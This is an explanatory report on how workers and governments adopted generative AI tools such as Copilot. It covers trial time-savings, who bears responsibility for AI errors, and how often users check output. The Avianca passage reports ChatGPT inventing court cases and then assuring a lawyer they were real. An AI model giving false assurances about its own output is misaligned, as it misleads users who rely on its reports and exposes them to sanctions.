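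Staff had mainly expected Copilot to save time, and it disappointed them most in this respect. Some found that prompting it until it gave a usable answer and checking the result took longer than doing the work themselves. Their hopes for quality were modest from the start and fell least.

Their opinions of Copilot worsened even as the share who felt at least fairly competent with it rose from 30% to 48%, so unfamiliarity does not explain the change. The North Carolina staff similarly found Copilot no harder to use but less useful. Familiarity with other AI tools may have raised expectations before the trial. Of the 153 people who answered the first survey, 79% had at least a little experience of generative AI in their private lives, and the Treasury told staff on its recruitment page that Copilot used the same technology as ChatGPT.

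Several participants found that Copilot did worse than the chatbots they used at home, partly because the Treasury's security settings limited its access to the internet. Participants also reported that it could not work across several Office programs at once. These were limits of one product as one employer had set it up, but someone with no other experience of AI might have taken them for limits of AI in general.

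By the end, 22% of respondents said they had used Copilot at least four times a week, and 39% had used it less than once a week or never. One participant lost confidence after finding obvious errors in "a few early tests". The trial's organisers noticed that disappointed people also stopped responding to messages about it, so the second survey probably missed some of the least satisfied, which would mean opinions fell further than the table shows.

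The managers of people in the trial saw little change. Of the 49 who responded, 65% reported no effect on the quality of their team's work and 80% reported no effect on whether it was on time. Staff may still have benefited, since a manager would probably not notice if someone saved ten minutes on meeting notes.

Like the Treasury's trial, the wider Australian government trial had problems with first impressions. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* reports that 77% of participants were positive about the technology, but iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that some had a poor first experience. It adds that others often forgot Copilot was there because it was hard to notice inside Office, which is a barrier to adoption rather than a sign of distrust.

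### How much time British civil servants saved

The British trials were much larger, but the three main evaluations did not survey staff before they got Copilot. These evaluations are therefore better evidence of how staff used Copilot than of how their beliefs changed.

The largest trial ran in 12 government organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 20,000 staff received licences and 7,115 answered a survey near the end. Respondents estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average, although 17% noticed no clear saving. The estimate is rough because people chose from ranges such as "more than an hour" and the evaluators used the middle of each range.

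Survey respondents were also probably keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, but Microsoft's usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, compared what 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence reported about their work. After adjusting for differences in jobs, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

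HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, assigned 3,000 Copilot licences at random. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes in a full-time week, or 12 minutes a day, after the department adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

| Trial | Who received Copilot | Basis of the estimate | Time saved per day |
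|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Staff in 12 organisations | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Volunteers and nominees | Users compared with non-users | 19 minutes |
| HM Revenue and Customs | Staff chosen at random | Users' estimates, adjusted for uneven use and who responded | About 12 minutes |

The estimates shrink as the methods become more cautious, though differences between the departments' work may also contribute. All three estimates rely on what people said about their own time. Even saving 12 minutes a day would be useful, but it is far less than most Treasury staff had expected, which was help with a quarter to a half of their work.

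A small saving can be enough to make people want to keep Copilot. In the 12-organisation trial, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 50% of users recalled being extremely interested in a licence when they first heard of Copilot, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The users answered both questions after months with Copilot, so the first figure depends on memory, which weakens the apparent contrast with the Treasury result. People can also be disappointed by a tool and still object to losing it, especially when their employer pays for it.

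### Testing the work itself

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024. For its report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary of what they used it for during one week in November. They recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

Unlike the other trials, the evaluators then corrected for wasted time by counting it as a loss when someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. After this correction, users saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.8 hours on summarising research. They saved no time on presentations and lost half an hour on making images. The estimated saving on data analysis fell from two hours to 0.6.

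To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people do short office tasks in February and March 2025, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
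| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 19 |

With two or three people in each group, one skilled or careless participant could have changed any of these averages. The slide also had to present the results of the Excel task, so a mistake in Excel could carry over to the slide. But the pattern matches the behaviour of the North Carolina staff, who kept using Copilot for summaries and messages but used it less than planned for charts and slides. It also matches use across the 12 British organisations, where at most 23% of licence holders used Copilot in Excel in any 30-day period and 24% in PowerPoint, compared with 71% in Teams. This is some evidence that experience made people's beliefs more accurate rather than merely lowering their hopes.

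Using Copilot did not correct every mistaken belief about it, however. The diary keepers believed that it saved them time on data analysis, but people observed using it for that work were slower and less accurate than those without it. Someone who finished a slide eight minutes sooner could easily be pleased with Copilot and not notice that the slide was wrong. In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information from Copilot, 43% said they had not, and the rest were unsure, had not used it or gave no answer. Those who had seen no errors may have been lucky, missed them, or used Copilot only for tasks with few facts to get wrong, such as softening the tone of an email.

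All these results describe Copilot in 2024 and 2025. AI has improved quickly at computer tasks, so the poor results for spreadsheets and slides may be the first to go out of date.

### People who did not ask for Copilot

Most of these trials provide little evidence about people who would rather not use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that participants in the wider Australian trial nominated themselves, and the Treasury's participants had all applied to take part. Volunteers have more room for disappointment than sceptics do, which may be one reason why falling expectations are easier to find in these trials than rising ones.

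The Department for Business and Trade assigned about 30% of its Copilot licences at random, and the people who received them were as satisfied as the volunteers. This suggests reluctant staff can come to like Copilot once they have it. But only about 54 of the roughly 300 people with randomly assigned licences returned a usable diary, compared with about 246 of the roughly 700 volunteers, so the results may leave out people who disliked or ignored Copilot.

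The department also spoke to six employees who had never had a licence. They were curious about Copilot, but unsure what it could do in their jobs and worried about where their data would go. One wondered whether it ran in the background and picked up everything they wrote, as they suspected a smart speaker might. The employees said examples of colleagues using it successfully would help them decide whether to adopt it. These interviews fit the idea that unfamiliarity causes distrust better than most of the survey evidence does, though six people are too few to show how common such doubts are. At HM Revenue and Customs, 46% of non-users mentioned security and data privacy, so the worry about data, at least, is widespread.

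## Responsibility for errors in professional work

A payroll administrator might accept that a chatbot gets 99 out of 100 tax questions right and still refuse to use it, because her manager will blame her for the one it gets wrong. A demonstration would not change her mind, because she already judges the tool correctly. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave distrust of accuracy as a major reason, but some may think mistakes are common while others may expect to be blamed for them. Interviews can separate these two worries better than a poll can, although they cover far fewer people.

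### A new assistant for HR questions

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez et al., 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. The company had added generative AI to a tool that staff use to search for information on pay, leave and benefits. If the tool found enough material in the company's HR articles, it wrote an answer with links to its sources. Otherwise it only listed search results. Employees could still use the company's older search system.

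The researchers examined search records from six countries, surveyed 25 employees in six others and interviewed ten people. All ten had office jobs, and six had helped introduce or support the new tool.

On a five-point scale, the average helpfulness rating rose from 3.12 for the old system to 3.76 for the new one, and the average trust rating rose from 3.72 to 3.92. Employees trusted the new tool slightly more than the old one, but trust rose less than helpfulness, and the researchers see a gap between the two. With 25 people, a rise of 0.20 is the same as five of them each choosing one point higher, so it could easily be due to chance. Trust in the old system was also already fairly high. The ratings covered the whole tool, although only 343 of the 1,226 searches in its records (28%) produced an AI answer.

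About half of the employees surveyed (52%) said they never or rarely clicked on the sources under an AI answer. Some may have checked in other ways. Interviewees described comparing an answer with the old system, judging whether it sounded plausible, or asking a colleague, a manager or the HR department. They used these methods most when a question was personal or complicated. One said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," and would talk to their manager, colleagues and spouse first. Another thought employees trusted the tool too much because it came from their own company.

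The same interviewee who would not sell a house was responsible for the AI product and described what the company told its staff: "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." The interviewee then asked how anyone could get employees to use the tool if they knew they carried the responsibility. Ali and colleagues did not measure the warning's effect. It could make people avoid the tool or check its answers more carefully, and many might ignore it, as they ignore other software warnings. The company could find out by showing the warning to a random half of its staff and comparing how the two halves use the tool.

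The warning also places responsibility on people who cannot fix the cause of many errors. Some poor answers came from outdated or badly labelled HR articles, but employees sometimes blamed the AI. Suppose an article gives last year's rules on parental leave, and the tool summarises it correctly. An employee who plans her leave around the answer has not misused the AI, and clicking on the source would only show her the same old rules.

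Some workers avoided AI tools for reasons other than worry about errors. Interviewees said that factory workers often had no laptop and might not know the official terms for what they wanted to ask. Long-serving employees already knew the rules or whom to call.

### Who answers for a mistake in medicine, law and government

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States: six from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Most were practitioners, and the rest were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. All knew something about AI and had dealt with it in their field, so their views are not those of typical non-users.

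Many participants were unsure who would be liable if AI contributed to a bad decision. In medicine, it might be the doctor, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. One participant pointed out that doctors pay for expensive malpractice insurance, and said that a doctor who is liable for a patient would not want instructions from an algorithm unless using it also removed that liability. The answer was clearer in law, where the lawyer still answers to the client even though some AI suppliers promise to cover a law firm's losses from a chatbot's errors.

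AI mistakes can also be harder to defend. A manager can explain a colleague's error by saying that the colleague skipped a step, but may have no such explanation for an algorithm's error. A participant from law similarly said that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a software-generated score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. That software is not generative AI, and several participants preferred chatbots to other AI tools because they can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. However, the chatbot's explanation may also be wrong.

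Participants were more comfortable using AI where mistakes did little harm or were easy to notice. One used it for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula usually fails as soon as you enter it. Some wrong formulas give a believable number instead, which a payroll administrator would have more reason to fear. But some people use AI even when the stakes are high. Lawyers use it to search through the documents in a lawsuit, although missing an important one could harm the client and have serious consequences for the lawyers. Without AI, someone has to read a huge number of documents and can also miss things.

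Most of the false beliefs that participants described involved too much confidence in AI. One participant said that people wrongly assume AI is neutral and objective. Another said that some doctors know too little about modern AI to tell a good model from a bad one. There was less evidence of people having too little confidence in AI, but the experience of one participant, a public health worker, shows how this could happen. The worker asked a model for ways to explain vaccines to different communities, and it suggested comparing vaccines to a bulletproof vest when talking to Black Americans. When the worker repeated the test later, the model no longer did this. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt would have kept an outdated opinion of the model.

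People in all four fields said attitudes to AI had improved with exposure. For example, doctors at one hospital became more interested in AI after the hospital gave them a secure chatbot. Familiarity may have helped, but the tools had also improved, and the hospital's approval may have made doctors less afraid of blame. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

### Why frequent users settle for "good enough"

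Even people who like AI often keep it away from part of their work. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including an accountant, a pharmacist and a radiologist. The researchers, some of whom worked for the chip maker Intel, chose people who used AI often. The interviews therefore show where willing users choose not to use AI, but provide little evidence about why other people never start using it.

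Chatbots sometimes gave workers information that was irrelevant to their task. A radiologist looking into an adult man's scan received suggestions about children's diseases. A research analyst who wanted a list of doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine got physicists, apparently because they also have the title "Dr". Moss and colleagues call this "context collapse", the mixing of information that belongs to different situations. They call it "context rot" when a chatbot keeps using information that is no longer relevant. After a biologist told ChatGPT that a technique suited an experiment, it kept recommending that technique even when asked for new ideas.

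An expert can spot these mistakes, but someone new to the job might not. The mistakes also create work, because users have to supply the missing background, keep a separate conversation for each project and check that the chatbot has not mixed up the projects.

Many participants therefore reserved AI for tasks where a rough result was good enough or there was no single right answer, such as brainstorming or planning a lesson. The research analyst asked for eight-sentence summaries and cut them down to two or three sentences for a newsletter. Workers have less to verify in tasks like these, and less to be blamed for, which may be one reason writing is such a large share of AI use at work. A payroll administrator can see at a glance whether a chatbot has made her email politer, but she has to recalculate a deduction to know it is right.

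Responsibility for the result does not stop everyone from using AI for important work, especially when the tool shows where its answer came from. One physician pasted 20 or 30 pages of a patient's records into an AI tool to summarize the hospital stay. During ward rounds, the same physician used another tool, which draws its answers from medical papers, to look up whether a patient with kidney disease could start a particular drug. A mistake could have been serious in both cases.

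### Lawyers and invented cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a court filing in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer had done the research, asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and got the answer that they were. The other had signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

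The lawyer who signed the filing was responsible for it even though he had not used ChatGPT himself. A careful lawyer who never uses a chatbot can therefore have good reason to worry about AI, because a colleague might use one. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. One participant told Yu and Talwalkar that even using ChatGPT for legal work had become a little shameful.

Products made for lawyers reduce errors by searching real case law. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested several of these products on more than 200 legal questions, and published the results in 2025. About 17% of the answers from Lexis+ AI contained false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. For Westlaw's AI-assisted research, the figure was about 33%. The companies have changed their products since, so these rates are probably out of date. But the test shows that a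 tool can cite a real case and still misdescribe what the court decided.

Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer, trusts ChatGPT with her emails but not with case law. This is sensible because she could be fined for errors in case law, but not for an email that is slightly too formal.

### When checking takes longer than the work

Suppose a lawyer needs a memo that cites ten cases. Researching and writing it without AI would take her 90 minutes. With a chatbot, she gets a draft in ten minutes, including the time she spends instructing it. She then needs one minute to confirm that a case exists, six minutes to read it and confirm that it supports the memo, and 15 minutes to replace a case that doesn't.

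| What the lawyer does with the draft | Total time | Compared with 90 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it unchecked | 10 minutes | Saves 80 minutes |
| Confirms only that each case exists | 20 minutes | Saves 70 minutes |
| Reads all ten cases and finds no errors | 70 minutes | Saves 20 minutes |
| Reads all ten and replaces one | 85 minutes | Saves 5 minutes |
| Reads all ten and replaces two | 100 minutes | Loses 10 minutes |

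Using the draft unchecked looks best only because the table leaves out what happens when an error reaches the court. If each of the ten citations has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is. If dealing with an invented case takes her 20 hours of corrections, apologies and hearings, she loses an average of almost two hours per memo, more than the 80 minutes she saved. Spending ten minutes confirming that the cases exist would remove most of this risk, but it would not catch a real case that the chatbot had misdescribed.

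Even a chatbot that made no mistakes would save the lawyer 20 minutes at most. She would still need an hour to read the cases, because she would not know in advance that its answers were right. To save much more time, she would need a quicker way to check them, such as a link to the exact paragraph that supports each claim, or someone else to accept responsibility for errors.

It can also be hard to know when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who calls the effort of checking AI's work a "verification burden". She points out that people usually know when something they are making is finished. But someone checking AI output does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

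A UK survey suggests that this burden is large. According to Onrec, a recruitment news site, respondents estimated that employees in their organisations spend an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking, correcting or redoing what it produces. If so, AI saves time only when the same work would otherwise take more than 5 hours 11 minutes. UnlikelyAI sponsored the survey and, as an AI company, may benefit if employers worry that other companies' tools are unreliable. Respondents were also partly estimating other people's time, which they are unlikely to have known precisely.

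Wilkins's conclusion that AI is more trouble than it's worth is too broad. The British Copilot trials reported modest time savings in ordinary office work, and some checks are quick. A payroll administrator needs less than a minute to compare the month's total with the amount due to leave the bank, though this check would miss two errors that cancel out.

### People who rarely check

Many users are not careful with AI output, though the examples so far might suggest that responsibility makes people careful. Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, asked workers how often they review AI output before using it.

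| How often workers review AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| Every time | 40% |
| Most of the time | 25% |
| Only when something seems off | 17% |
| They usually trust it as it is | 18% |

CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) covered more than 1,000 employed US adults. In the survey, 40% said they check AI output every time, but the true share could be lower because people may exaggerate how carefully they check. The 17% who check only when something seems off can catch obvious mistakes, but this method would not have caught the invented Avianca cases, which had realistic names and citations.

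Cawley (2026) reported in October, in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, that barely any workers verify AI output. Resume Now's figures are much higher, with almost two-thirds of workers checking at least most of the time.

People can feel responsible for checking a chatbot's answers and still rarely check them. In a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, the security software company F-Secure (2026) found that 89.5% felt responsible for checking a chatbot's answers, but 35.5% rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. If both figures describe the same people, at least a quarter of them felt responsible but rarely or never checked such answers. They were answering as consumers, and some may be more careful at work, where they could lose their job over an error.

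How much people edit AI output is weak evidence of how carefully they checked it. Epoch AI found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor changes, and largely redid 5%. A lawyer who reads every case an AI cites and finds them all correct makes no changes, so a lightly edited answer may have been checked thoroughly or not at all.

Engineers seem to check AI output more than most workers do. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey of more than 400 engineering professionals and students by Omni Calculator, which runs a calculator website. Nearly nine in ten respondents verified AI output before relying on it. Most use AI without fully trusting it, which would be consistent with calibrated trust if they check the riskiest results most carefully. Checking may also be easier for them because many engineering results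 are numbers they can recalculate.

Workers say they trust people's judgement over AI's. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* describes another Resume Now survey, in which 72% said they would follow a colleague if the colleague and AI disagreed. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports that only 17% of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work thought it could run with minimal human involvement. Workers who give these answers may still do little checking. A worker may believe that someone should review AI output but assume that her manager will do it. She may also prefer a colleague's opinion to AI's but never ask for it, and so never learn that the two disagree.

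In a survey for the software company GoTo, 70% of employees said they had used AI for sensitive or high-stakes tasks, up from 54% a year earlier, according to IT Brief UK. The tasks included legal work and decisions about staff. This category is broad and could include correcting the spelling in a dismissal letter as well as deciding whom to dismiss.

When someone doesn't check AI-generated work, somebody else often has to fix it. In an April 2026 survey, Founder Reports found that 63% of top executives and vice-presidents had needed to clean up work that relied on AI, compared with 38% of employees who don't manage anyone. This is probably partly because executives receive work from more people. The experience does not seem to have put them off AI. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that executives are twice as likely as ordinary workers to trust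 AI over their own judgement.

Workers who don't use AI may be less forgiving of its errors than those who do. If a colleague sends an AI summary of overtime with the wrong total to a payroll administrator who has never used a chatbot, she may spend an afternoon finding and correcting the mistake, and she has to answer for any payslip that repeats it.
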